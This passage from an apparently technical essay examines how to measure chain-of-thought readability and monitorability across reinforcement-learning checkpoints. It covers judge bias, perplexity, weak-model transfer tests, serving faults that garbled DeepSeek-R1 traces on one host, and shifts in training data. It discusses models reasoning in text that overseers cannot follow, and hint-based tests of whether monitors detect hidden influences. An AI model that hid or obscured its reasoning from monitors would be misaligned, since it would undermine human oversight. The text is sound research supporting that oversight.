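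The researchers tested the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by damaging good traces. When they encoded the text in Base64, replaced words with nonsense or switched language every few words, legibility scores fell to between 0% and 50% of the maximum. Removing paragraphs lowered coverage but often left legibility intact. The judge can therefore detect severe damage and distinguish missing steps from garbled language, but drift between neighbouring checkpoints would probably be much subtler.

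Subtle changes are hard to see on this scale because most traces score near the top. The five models tested averaged between 97.3% and 99.9% for legibility. When Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced the original judge, the ranking of the models stayed the same, but Qwen3 235B's average dropped from 97.3% to 93.6%. That 3.7-point drop is larger than the 2.6-point gap between the best and worst models under the original judge. The judge deducted marks mostly for circular or convoluted reasoning and found no non-standard encodings.

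The judge's ability and the question format also bias coverage scores. Emmons and colleagues note that the judge's ability determines which steps a trace can skip without losing marks, so a stronger judge may give the same trace a higher score. On a multiple-choice question, a trace in which the model admits to guessing at random gets full marks for coverage because it leaves out none of the model's reasoning. A checkpoint that admits more often to guessing could therefore score higher on coverage while writing less reasoning.

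### Counts of unusual words

Word counts don't depend on a judge's opinion. A program calculates, for example, the share of a trace's tokens in a non-Latin script or the number of times a listed word appears. The result is the same every time, but it reflects readability only indirectly. Bernick quotes "parted disclaim marinade" as an example of the incomprehensible snippets that evaluators have observed in OpenAI models. A non-Latin count would not flag that phrase. A count that includes Greek letters would also rise if later checkpoints used more physics notation, even if the traces were no harder to read.

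OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes reasoning whose readability is hard to score. Apollo Research found that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. Apollo also reported that the foreign words were often coherent substitutions within otherwise English sentences, and were more frequent when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops.

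The increase is about 34-fold, but how much harder the traces became to read depends on the reader. A bilingual person, or a monitor that can process both languages, might hardly notice a sensible substitution. Someone who reads only English could lose the meaning of a sentence if a word like "unless" were replaced.

The average share of foreign tokens does not show how they are distributed. If traces have 10,000 tokens, a share of 0.55% could mean 55 foreign tokens scattered through every trace, or 5,500 in one looping trace out of every hundred and none in the rest. Apollo's description suggests that both patterns occur, so a useful report would count coherent substitutions, incoherent substitutions and loops separately. The figures also compare finished models that may differ in many ways besides the amount of reinforcement learning, so they do not establish how that amount affects the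 share of foreign tokens.

### Perplexity and word variety

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a reference model. The reference model assigns each token a probability based on the text before it, and for N tokens the perplexity is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of ln(probability of each token))

A perplexity of 8 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Garbled text tends to have high perplexity, but so do rare chemical names and any language that the reference model handles poorly. Length also affects perplexity because later tokens have more context, which usually makes them easier to predict.

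The measure can fail completely when a model gets stuck in a loop. Suppose a trace starts with 1,000 tokens of ordinary prose at a perplexity of 8, then repeats one phrase for 9,000 tokens at a perplexity of 1.05. The average of the negative logarithms over the whole trace is (1,000 × 2.079 + 9,000 × 0.049) ÷ 10,000, or about 0.25, which gives a perplexity of about 1.3. The trace therefore scores as far more normal than the prose at its start, even though it collapsed into repetition.

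Length distorts word-variety measures more directly. The type-token ratio divides the number of different words in a text by the total number of words. "We add two and two and get four" has eight words, six of them different, so its ratio is 0.75. If the text continues "then we add two and get six", it has fifteen words but only eight different ones, and the ratio falls to 0.53. The second clause is as clear as the first, but it lowers the ratio because it reuses common words, as any longer text must.

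In many texts the number of different words grows roughly as a power of the total number of words. If it equals 10 times the square root of the total, a 1,000-word trace has 316 different words, a ratio of different words to total words of 0.32, and a 10,000-word trace has 1,000, a ratio of 0.10. A researcher who took low variety as a sign of decay would see a steep decline as traces grew longer. Averaging the ratio over windows of a fixed size, such as 500 words, removes most of this effect. The direction of a change is still hard to interpret, because random words raise the ratio and loops lower it, while ordinary prose falls in between.

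Counts of repeated phrases depend on length in a similar way. Wu and colleagues measured how often sequences of four or eight tokens recur in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's responses. Ordinary reinforcement learning increased repetition, and their editing method reduced it. Averaged over their five benchmarks, responses had 864 tokens before training, 963 after ordinary training and 597 with the editing method. Length changed in the same direction as repetition, so it could account for part of both results.

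### Tests on weaker models

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* measures readability by how much a trace helps a weaker model. The researchers collected 84,396 traces from 12 open reasoning models, one from each model for each of 5,000 competition mathematics problems, 448 GPQA questions and 1,585 logic questions from law school admission tests. They cut each trace at many points and gave the text before each cut to two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, which had up to 1,024 tokens to continue the reasoning and answer. To keep the comparison fair, they used only problems that all 12 reasoning models had solved.

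Their main score, called first-order transfer utility, is the small models' average accuracy over all the cuts, from the first 2% of a trace to the whole of it. A second score measures how evenly the points where a small model first succeeds are spread along the traces. It would be 0 if the first success always came at the same point and 100% if it came equally often at each of the 50 positions. This second score guards against traces that simply state the answer at the start.

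According to the abstract, the best-performing and the most efficient models ranked lowest. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model at 81%, ranked 11th of 12 for first-order transfer utility. Magistral-Small, which tied for the second-shortest traces, ranked last. Accuracy correlated with the score at −0.39, and at −0.37 after the researchers controlled for length.

The model ranking only partly supports this conclusion. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, both at 70% accuracy, came first and third, while Gemma-3-12B, with the shortest traces, came seventh. The rank correlation, calculated from only the 12 published positions, is weak, at about −0.17. Length correlated much more strongly with transfer utility, at +0.68, and longer traces scored better.

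This is why transfer utility and efficiency can rank the same traces in opposite orders. Efficiency, measured by token count, improves with every omitted step, including steps that a weak model needs. Transfer utility rewards a trace for including them. In an invented example, a strong model solves a problem in 200 tokens and leaves most of the algebra out, and another writes every step in 2,000 tokens. A weak model's accuracy after reading part of each might be:

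| Trace | First 25% | First 50% | First 75% | All | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, 200 tokens | 20% | 25% | 40% | 95% | 45% |
| Long, 2,000 tokens | 40% | 65% | 85% | 95% | 71% |
| Short, plus 200 tokens of needless checking | 25% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 78% |

The short trace is ten times as efficient and scores 26 points lower. The last row shows a less desirable effect, in which 200 tokens of checking after the answer raise the score by 33 points although the explanation has not changed. This happens because the cuts are percentages, so the added tokens push the entire solution into the first half of the trace.

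The researchers checked for both problems. A ranking adjusted for length correlated at 0.73 with the original ranking, and one that excluded cuts containing the correct answer correlated at 0.84 on average. The order of these finished models therefore stays mostly the same. The length adjustment would matter more across checkpoints, where traces may become several times longer.

Transfer utility and the ratings of Emmons and colleagues disagree about two models that appear in both studies:

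| Measure | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility, judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.7% | 99.2% |
| Legibility, judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 97.8% |
| Coverage, judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.7% | 98.1% |
| Shortness of traces, rank of 12 | 4th | 11th |
| First-order transfer utility, rank of 12 | 11th | 3rd |

GPT-OSS-120B scores higher than R1 on legibility and brevity but lower on coverage and transfer utility. The two studies used different sets of questions and the differences in the ratings are small, but the pattern makes sense. A weak model benefits more from seeing all the steps than from tidy prose, so transfer utility is probably closer to coverage than to legibility. The transfer utility paper acknowledges that human readers might respond differently.

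### Readability and monitorability

A monitor's success depends on what it can detect, and the g-mean squared score measures this directly:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of traces with the target behaviour that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of other traces that it doesn't flag. G-mean squared is the product of the two. A monitor with rates of 90% and 80% scores 0.72, one that flags half of all traces at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. Accuracy can be more misleading when misbehaviour is rare. If only 5% of traces contain it, a monitor that never flags anything is 95% accurate, but its g-mean squared is 0.

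Suppose a model starts to reason in Chinese about English questions. Its legibility falls from 4 to 0 on the scale of Emmons and colleagues. A monitor that reads Chinese as well as English may keep its true positive rate of 90% and true negative rate of 80%, which would leave g-mean squared, the product of the two, at 0.72. If the model instead keeps writing clear English but stops mentioning the hint that determined its answer, legibility stays at 4, but g-mean squared falls to 0.32 if the true positive rate drops to 40%.

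*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* tested how well its measure, transfer utility, predicts a monitor's success. A larger model inserted errors into traces, and Phi-3-Mini judged whether each trace was correct. On mathematics, the monitor was more precise on traces from models with higher transfer utility, meaning that a larger share of the traces it flagged were wrong. The correlation was 0.90, and 0.84 after controlling for length. The same control lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.73 on the law school questions and from 0.77 to −0.09 on GPQA, where length could account for the whole relation.

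The researchers suggest that a small model can recheck arithmetic or formal logic from the trace, but cannot work out scientific facts that it never learned. If so, a study that tests checkpoints only on mathematics could overestimate how much readable traces help a monitor in other subjects.

Precision also depends on the share of traces that are wrong, whereas g-mean squared does not. If a monitor flags 90% of wrong traces and passes 80% of correct ones, its precision is 82% when half the traces are wrong and 33% when a tenth are. Accuracy usually rises during reinforcement learning, so precision can fall from one checkpoint to the next even if the monitor's two rates stay the same.

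### Controls for the instruments

A fair comparison first requires a frozen judge, meaning one version of one model with the same prompt and settings. It should score all the checkpoints together in random order. Settings matter because they can change a judge's accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that turning on Qwen3-32B's thinking mode lowered its average accuracy as a judge from 58% to 53%. Researchers who keep the traces can rescore them all if the judge becomes unavailable. Freezing a judge does not remove its biases.

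Blind human ratings can measure those biases. The raters should not know which checkpoint wrote a trace, and they should resemble the intended readers, which may mean chemists for chemistry or bilingual people for mixed text. Their ratings show how often the judge catches unreadable traces and how often it wrongly flags readable ones. The researcher can then correct the share that the judge flagged:

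true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

In the earlier example, the late checkpoint had a flagged share of 26%, a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 15%. The formula gives 0.11 ÷ 0.55, or 20%, the correct value. The early checkpoint's figures also give 20%, so the false trend disappears. The correction needs separate rates for short and long traces, and enough ratings to estimate them. With 100 unreadable traces in a length band, a true positive rate of 70% has a standard error of almost 5 points.

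Researchers can test a readability measure without human raters by scoring altered copies of a trace. They can add clear, relevant text, or translate Chinese passages into English, and compare the new score with the original. Suppose traces grew by 5,000 tokens during training while their score worsened by 1.0 on a 1-to-10 scale. If adding 5,000 tokens of clear text to a trace worsens its score by 0.8, length may explain most of the change. For a judge that estimates percentages, researchers can also score each half of a trace separately. If the halves get 4% and 6%, the whole should get about 5%, and a score of 12% means the judge is reacting to length.

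Reporting several instruments together helps because their biases differ. Longer traces tend to raise transfer utility and lower the type-token ratio, so a decline in both is hard to attribute to length. Chinese substitutions raise a non-Latin count but should have little effect on the coverage rating of a judge that reads Chinese. If the count rises and coverage holds steady, the model has probably changed its language but still writes out its reasoning. Researchers should choose the instruments before looking at the scores, because one out of half a dozen will probably show a trend by chance.

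## Garbled traces caused by the serving setup

A checkpoint is a file of weights. To get a trace from it, a server has to load the weights onto chips, put the question in the format the model was trained on, pick each token from the model's probabilities and decide when to stop. A fault in any of these steps can garble or cut off a trace, even if the same weights would otherwise produce a readable one.

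### From saved weights to text

Servers store numbers with limited precision. BF16, a common 16-bit format, rounds 1.00012 to 1.0. Rounding also makes the order of addition matter. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives about 1.0078 in BF16, but adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1. The number of chips and the number of questions in a batch affect this order, so they slightly change the model's probabilities. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the server picks, and the rest of the trace may then differ.

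Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size, with the server always picking the most probable token. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1, accuracy on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 9 points across the 12 setups. The length of its response to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. For a non-reasoning model of the same size, the figures were under 2 points and 211 tokens. All four standard deviations fell to zero with 32-bit precision.

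This probably adds noise more than it garbles traces. In one example from the paper, the competing tokens are "know" and "have", and either could continue a sensible sentence. Averaging over many attempts also reduces the noise. But many hosts also compress the weights to 8 or 4 bits (quantization). That changes the model's probabilities in a consistent way, so averaging does not remove the effect.

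The chat template is code that adds markers to show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The model card for *DeepSeek-R1* advises against a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the question). It also recommends starting each response with the marker that opens the reasoning, because the model sometimes skips its reasoning. A host that omits this marker will get some empty traces, which make the model's reasoning look more readable because they contain no unreadable passages. R1-0528, a May 2025 update, accepts a system prompt and does not need the marker, according to NVIDIA's page for it.

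Sampling temperature, T, controls how often the server picks improbable tokens. The server raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose one sensible token has a probability of 99.9% and 1,000 nonsensical tokens share the other 0.1% equally. At a temperature of 1, the server picks a nonsensical token about 10 times in 10,000. At 1.2, it does so about 100 times in 10,000, and at 0.6, about once in 10 million. Another setting, top-p, discards the least probable tokens. With top-p at 0.95, the server would never pick a nonsensical token in this example, but it could if the host ignored the setting.

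The best temperature varies between models. R1's model card recommends 0.6 and warns of endless repetition or incoherent text outside the range from 0.5 to 0.7. For DeepSeek's later V4 Pro, the hosting company Together AI passes on a recommendation of 1.0 and warns that lower temperatures can make the trace collapse. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, investigated users' reports of odd benchmark scores and traced many of them to wrong sampling settings. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that the company then fixed the temperature at 1.0 and top-p at 0.95 for its models' thinking mode.

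A token limit ends the response whether or not the model has finished. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, cites average reasoning lengths on AIME 2025 of about 12,000 tokens per question for R1 and 23,000 for R1-0528. A 16,000-token limit would therefore fit an average R1 trace but cut off an average R1-0528 trace. A judge model might mark the truncated trace as incoherent, and a study that excludes responses without an answer would drop it.

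Bugs in the hosting software can look like language drift. In August and September 2025, three bugs intermittently degraded Anthropic's Claude models. According to notes on the company's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, one was a server misconfiguration that sometimes gave the wrong tokens a high probability. It put Thai and Chinese characters into English responses, so a researcher counting non-Latin script would have recorded language mixing. Another bug sent some requests to the wrong servers, 0.8% at first and 16% at the peak, and affected users tended to keep getting the same servers. A researcher could therefore have tested one model entirely on the wrong servers and the next on the right ones. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the problems first looked like normal variation.

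Serving setups vary more for open models, because any company can host them. *Forty Questions* (2026) tested 104 endpoints (each is one host's version of one model) through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hosting companies. Some hosts declared 16-bit precision, others declared 8-bit or 4-bit, and some declared nothing. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists context windows and safety wrappers as further differences. *Token Arena* (2026) found a 9.5-point gap on AIME 2025 between the best and worst of 19 endpoints for the same model, gpt-oss-120B.

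### Why longer traces suffer more

A longer trace gives a fault more chances to occur. The damage can also spread, because the model continues from whatever text is already there, including any garbled words. In the worst case, a single bad token tips the model into nonsense from which it never recovers. If each token has a small probability f of causing such a collapse, the expected share of garbled text in a trace of L tokens is

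garbled share = 1 − (1 − e^(−fL)) ÷ (fL)

When f is 1 in 20,000, about 5% of the text is garbled in traces of 2,000 tokens and about 37% in traces of 20,000. Dividing by the number of tokens does not correct for this difference, because the garbled share is already a proportion of the text.

A fault can therefore create a trend even if it affects every checkpoint equally. If training lengthens traces from 2,000 tokens to 20,000 on this faulty server, readability will seem to collapse, although a healthy server might show no change. Similarly, Kimi's test suite for hosts includes AIME 2025 with a limit of 98,304 tokens because long responses expose quantization damage and bugs in the server's stored results for earlier tokens that short benchmarks miss.

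### The DeepSeek-R1 re-run

Arun Jose's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reported that R1 often wrote gibberish. This surprised nostalgebraist, who had used R1 a great deal and found its traces fluent except on badly configured servers. On those servers, the model sometimes produced "token soup", a jumble of unrelated words that could also appear in its final answers. In 2026, nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with a different host, and *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* describes both runs.

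Jose used the first 100 questions of GPQA Diamond and removed the answer choices to make the questions harder. R1 answered each question three times, and GPT-4o scored the traces, giving higher scores to less readable text. Jose's settings allowed two hosts on OpenRouter, but every request went to one of them, Targon.

By the time of the re-run, neither host still offered R1, and OpenRouter divided the requests between Novita and Azure. Many of Azure's responses had no final answer, apparently because the model had reached a length limit before it finished reasoning. This had happened occasionally with Targon, but it was much more common with Azure. So nostalgebraist ran the experiment again using only Novita, with Jose's code and other settings unchanged.

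| Measure | Targon, as published | Targon, recalculated | Novita |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 4.30 | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Scores of 3 or more | 70% | 79.3% | 33% |
| Scores of 5 or more | 45% | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Scores of 7 or more | 29.4% | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | – | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | – | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | – | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The published average matches Jose's stored data, but nostalgebraist could not reproduce the published percentages from any of the stored runs. A simple mix-up over cutoffs would not explain this, because the published percentages are too low at a cutoff of 3 and too high at 5 and 7. The published figures and those from the stored runs are both far above Novita's, so the discrepancy does not affect the comparison.

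Both runs used the same requested model, questions, code and judge. GPT-4o's biases are therefore unlikely to explain such a large gap, and the extra gibberish must have come from how Targon served the model. In principle, though, Novita could have been the faulty host. Jose recalled that the hosts with readable traces were marked as serving a quantized R1, so perhaps compression had made the model's output more readable than it would naturally be. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, however, both hosts used the same 8-bit format.

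The best test would have been to compare both hosts with DeepSeek's own service, but DeepSeek no longer offered R1. Readability could not show which host was right, because R1's normal readability was in dispute. Accuracy was the next best test, since a fault in the serving software is much more likely to make a model worse at graduate-level science than better. Novita's R1 gave more correct answers and fewer incorrect ones, so nostalgebraist concluded that Targon's was probably the damaged version.

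The increase in correct answers is weak evidence by itself. If we treat the 300 responses from each host as independent, the 3.9-point difference has a standard error of about 4 points. The 11.5-point drop in incorrect answers is about three standard errors, which is much harder to explain by chance.

In the re-run, on questions with an average score of 7 or more on Targon, 78% of Targon's answers were incorrect, against 48% of Novita's. This probably overstates the gap, because choosing the questions on which Targon did worst also selects for bad luck, and a second run on Targon might have done better on them too. The comparison over all 100 questions does not have this problem.

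None of this shows which part of Targon's setup was at fault. But *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also describes difficulty reproducing unreadable reasoning in open models, which gives the overall conclusion some independent support.

### Jose's reply

The re-run convinced Jose that bad serving setups had contaminated his results and that some of the paper's claims therefore lacked good evidence. He wrote that he should have tested the model's abilities on different hosts instead of relying on OpenRouter's labels. He thought the paper's results for Qwen models were less sensitive to the host, but he was not confident.

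Jose disagreed with one inference drawn from the re-run. Targon's garbled traces had a high error rate, which was taken as evidence that the gibberish had not helped the model reach the right answer. Jose replied that unreadable reasoning might still help, even if readable reasoning would help more. That would be worrying, because the model could then use text that an overseer cannot follow. He pointed to another experiment in the paper, with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, in which readability and accuracy had very little overall correlation, though on many individual questions accuracy rose or fell as readability increased.

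In response, nostalgebraist said they had claimed only that gibberish helped less than readable reasoning would, and agreed that the re-run had not tested whether it was better than nothing. To test that, a researcher could stop each trace where the gibberish begins and make the model answer immediately. Suppose accuracy is 50% with readable traces, 20% with garbled ones and 10% when the model has to stop early. The gibberish would then be helping somewhat, as Jose suggested, even though the fault had lowered accuracy by 30 points. But the researcher would have to run this test on a properly working server to learn anything about reinforcement learning.

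### Settings that suit one checkpoint and not another

Changing the host moved R1's average score by 2 points with no training. Anyone who compares an earlier model on one host with a later model on another could mistake a difference of that size for an effect of training.

Sampling every checkpoint with the same settings does not fully solve the problem. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the developers sampled traces at a temperature of 1 in the first of R1's two reinforcement learning stages. They lowered it to 0.7 in the second because higher temperatures were producing incoherent text. Checkpoints from the second stage might therefore look worse at a temperature of 1 even if they write clearly at 0.7.

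Here are some invented scores for two such checkpoints, again with higher scores for less readable text:

| Checkpoint | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Late | 2.3 | 4.4 |

With both checkpoints at temperature 1.0, training seems to have made the traces much less readable, but at 0.6 it seems to have made almost no difference. If each checkpoint gets the temperature from its own stage of training, say 1.0 for the early one and about 0.6 for the late one, readability seems to improve slightly. The full table is more informative than any of these comparisons because it shows that the late checkpoint is more sensitive to temperature. An overseer should give most weight to results at the temperature that users will get in practice.

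### One inference stack and an accuracy check

The main control is to run every checkpoint on one inference stack, with the same software version, precision, chips and batch size. The template and token limit should also stay the same, unless a checkpoint needs a different template to work properly. Ideally, researchers should run the checkpoints on their own machines. If they can't, they should choose a single host and stop the routing service from switching to another, as *Forty Questions* did. The token limit should be high enough for the longest traces, and they should report how many traces reach it at each checkpoint.

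A fault shared by all checkpoints can still hurt later ones more, so the stack also needs an accuracy check. DeepSeek's published scores on GPQA Diamond are 71.5% for R1 and 75.8% for R1-Zero. R1's model card lists the settings as a temperature of 0.6, top-p of 0.95, a limit of 32,768 tokens and 64 responses per question. A researcher who gets a much lower score under those conditions should find the fault before scoring any traces for readability. The questions must be in their standard form, which Jose's were not, so Jose's 36.6% cannot be compared with the published 71.5%. For intermediate checkpoints, the accuracy that developers recorded during training can serve as the target.

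Passing the check does not prove that the serving stack is sound. On Targon, a fifth of the traces scored 7 or more for unreadability, yet accuracy was only 3.9 percentage points below Novita's. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared six outside hosts of a DeepSeek model with the official service. All six gave distributions of short answers that differed measurably from the official service's, but the size of the difference had little relation to accuracy on GPQA Diamond.

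Longer tasks may reveal serving problems more clearly. The host with the most extreme deviations in that audit passed 82.6% of the quarter of command-line tasks with the least exposure to the model, and 13.6% of the quarter with the most. This is only suggestive, because longer tasks are probably harder anyway and the host's shortfall did not grow steadily from one quarter to the next. It is still a good reason to include a benchmark with long responses in the accuracy check and to read a random sample of traces for token soup.

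Researchers can also compare the output tokens directly. *DiFR* (2025) sent 2,000 prompts to five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, with each host always picking the most probable token, and checked the output against a 16-bit copy of the model run locally. The degree of mismatch varied substantially between hosts. A large mismatch shows that a host is running the model differently, though not necessarily worse. For checkpoints, researchers can use a simpler test and repeat part of the study on a second serving stack. If readability declines on only one stack, the serving setup is at least part of the cause.

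## Changes in data and settings during the training run

Even when every checkpoint is served in the same way to make the test fair, training conditions may have changed between checkpoints. Developers often change the mixture of tasks, their difficulty, the token limit or the reward partway through a long run. A change in readability at a later checkpoint could then come from the additional training or from the new conditions.

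### Training in stages

R1-Zero's training run had two stages. The token limit was 32,768 until step 8,200, when it doubled to 65,536. DeepSeek-AI reports that accuracy and trace length both jumped at the change. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) reproduces the length curve with a caption that describes growth with training steps. The caption is accurate, but a reader who sees only the curve could attribute the jump to ordinary training.

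A higher length limit allows longer traces and also changes which ones are rewarded. *MiroMind-M1* (2025), which describes a series of mathematics models, gives zero reward to attempts that exceed the limit. Under that rule, a correct trace of 40,000 tokens would earn no reward at R1-Zero's original limit but full reward at the later one. Developers can instead leave cut-off attempts out of the update. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, the Skywork-OR1 team tested this but rejected it because it brought no benefit in the later stages.

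The effect of a new token limit varies between runs. *R-Horizon* (2025), a study of problems chained together, describes a run whose limit rose from 8,000 to 16,000 at step 600 and to 32,000 at step 1,400, each time after performance had levelled off. In the last stage, responses grew much longer but accuracy barely improved.

Some developers use a rule to determine when to raise the limit. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a model to run code while it solves mathematics problems, raised the limits on tokens and code runs whenever more than 10% of attempts hit them. The token limit rose at steps 120 and 280, and the limit on code runs at steps 140 and 320. Accuracy improved after each increase. Between the first change and the last, both limits stayed constant for at most 140 steps at a time. The rule also makes the limit partly a mediator, since training lengthens the traces, longer traces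 trigger a higher limit, and the higher limit allows still longer traces. As with trace length, whether to include that chain depends on which effect the researcher wants to estimate.

Developers may also change several settings at once. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) describes three stages with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. Both the limit and the training algorithm changed between the first two stages, so comparing checkpoints from those stages cannot separate their effects.

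Liu, Diao and colleagues of NVIDIA (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, give an unusually complete record of such changes. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in eight consecutive runs, watched its test scores and response lengths, and stepped in when something went wrong:

| Run | What changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start: mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens | Responses shortened, then lengthened; test scores eventually worsened |
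| 2 | Reset of the reference model and the optimiser | Scores improved at a fairly stable length |
| 3 | Instruction-following tasks added | Length suddenly grew as the model repeated answers without stopping |
| 4–5 | Penalty for responses that do not end properly | Length fell modestly; gains levelled off |
| 6–7 | 32 attempts per question instead of 16, with two more resets | Length and scores rose again |
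| 8 | Limit raised to 16,000 tokens; back to 16 attempts | Small gains on hard mathematics, larger ones elsewhere |

A plot of readability across these runs would probably show a decline in run 3, when the model got stuck repeating itself, and a recovery in runs 4 and 5. The developers had added a penalty for repetition, so the recovery would not show that more training alone fixes the problem. The amount of training per step also changes. Each step in runs 6 and 7 covers twice as many traces, because the number of attempts per question doubled while the number of questions stayed the same.

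### Changes in the mixture of tasks

A change in the task mixture can produce a trend even if training has no effect on readability. Suppose traces for task A always score 2 for unreadability and traces for task B always score 5. If B supplies 20% of the traces at an early checkpoint, the average is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6. If B's share later rises to 60%, the average becomes 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.8. This 1.2-point rise looks like a decline in readability, although readability has not changed within either task.

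The average can even move in the opposite direction from both tasks. If training improves A's score from 2 to 1.5 and B's from 5 to 4.5, the late average is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 3.3, which is 0.7 points worse than the early average of 2.6.

Researchers can remove this effect by scoring each task separately and then averaging the scores with the same weights at every checkpoint. As with trace length, the result can depend on the weights. If task A's score worsens from 2 to 3 while task B's stays at 5, the average worsens by 0.8 points with the early weights and by 0.4 with the late ones, so researchers should report the separate scores alongside the average.

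This problem arises when researchers use traces from training batches, which are convenient because the model produces them anyway and many teams log them. It does not arise with a fixed test set, where every checkpoint answers the same questions and all the answers are counted. However, changes in training can still affect the results on a fixed test set. If the developers switched from mathematics to code at step 5,000, for example, the switch may have changed how the model writes about every subject, including those in the test.

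The mix of problems in the training batches can shift even if the developers don't change the dataset. *Scaling Up RL* uses a filter from the DAPO project that drops problems the model always or never solves. Early in a run, the model might sometimes solve the easy problems and never the hard ones, so the filter keeps only the easy ones. Later, it might always solve the easy problems and sometimes the hard ones, so the filter keeps only the hard ones.

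Other rules change the mixture deliberately. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DataFlex-RL*, tested one that gives more weight to subjects where the model lags behind:

share of a subject ∝ exp(highest average reward of any subject − average reward of this subject)

If the average rewards are 0.8 in mathematics, 0.3 in logic and 0.5 in science, the subjects make up about 25%, 41% and 34% of each batch. Once the average reward in logic rises to 0.8, logic's share falls to 30% and science's rises to 40%. A researcher who samples from these batches will therefore get fewer logic traces as the model improves at logic.

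### How much the data can matter

Researchers can test how much the training data matters by training the same model on different data for the same number of steps. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) did this with two models that could already write long reasoning traces, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate R1. The results show how strongly data can affect a property of traces that the reward does not target, although the property measured was monitorability, not readability.

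The training data consisted of 5,000 mathematics problems, 5,000 coding problems, 3,600 science problems and 5,000 instruction-following tasks, in which a program checks whether the response obeys stated constraints. Each model had one run on each type of data, one on all four types, and one on everything except instruction following. These runs all lasted 800 steps, with 16 attempts per question and a limit of 4,096 tokens. The reward depended only on correctness and format.

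To measure monitorability, the researchers added a misleading hint to each test question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a certain wrong answer. A monitor, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, read the response and judged whether the hint had influenced it. The score is a version of g-mean squared, adjusted for wrong answers the model would have given without the hint. If the model gives the hinted answer 50% of the time with the hint and 10% without it, the hint accounts for four fifths of the hinted answers. A monitor that flags 60% of all the hinted answers gets a true positive rate of 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 75%.

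The gains below are averages over both models on tests of science, code and general knowledge:

| Training data | Best gain by step 300 | Further gain, steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All four types | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The late figures are measured from the early peak, which makes later progress look smaller than it was. The rows can still be compared, because the calculation is the same in each. Someone who had only the mathematics run would conclude that monitorability declines slightly after step 300, whereas someone who had only the run on all four types would conclude that it keeps improving. The averages also hide some losses. Training Qwen3-4B on science reduced its monitorability slightly on science questions and substantially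 on code.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the full mixture's better late results to its diversity, but the cause may instead be that the model saw each question less often. If each step used 128 questions, 800 steps used 102,400. The model would then see each question about 20 times in a run on 5,000 mathematics problems and about 28 times in the science run, but only five or six times in the run on all 18,600 questions. Training on 18,600 mathematics problems would separate the effect of repetition from that of variety.

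The researchers also tried a staged run, with 600 steps on everything except instruction following and then 600 steps on instruction following alone. It reached the highest peak score for both models:

| Starting model | Instruction following only | All four types | All except instruction following | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.603 | 0.633 | 0.542 | 0.639 |
| R1-trained Qwen, 1.5B | 0.388 | 0.500 | 0.420 | 0.566 |

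The staged run had 1,200 steps and the others had 800, so the comparison mixes the effect of the new data with the effect of longer training. For Qwen3-4B, the staged run's advantage over training on all four types is only 0.006. Its advantage over the mixture without instruction following is much larger for both models, and judging by the late gains in the first table, 400 more steps on that mixture probably would not have closed the gap.

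Instruction-following data may raise monitorability scores without making a model's prose more readable. The monitor is prompted to check whether the response explicitly mentions the hint, which is part of the question, so a model trained to obey every detail of its instructions might mention hints more often. Xiong and colleagues found that checkpoints that paid more attention to the question tended to score higher, and they warn that this could give a false sense of monitorability.

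### Token limits and difficulty

Two further experiments changed the token limit and the difficulty of the problems. Both used only the 1.5-billion-parameter model and lasted 400 steps on mathematics. Easy problems were those with 8 to 16 correct answers in 16 attempts, hard ones had 1 to 8, and the medium set was a mixture. The run with medium problems and a limit of 4,096 tokens served as the reference in both experiments:

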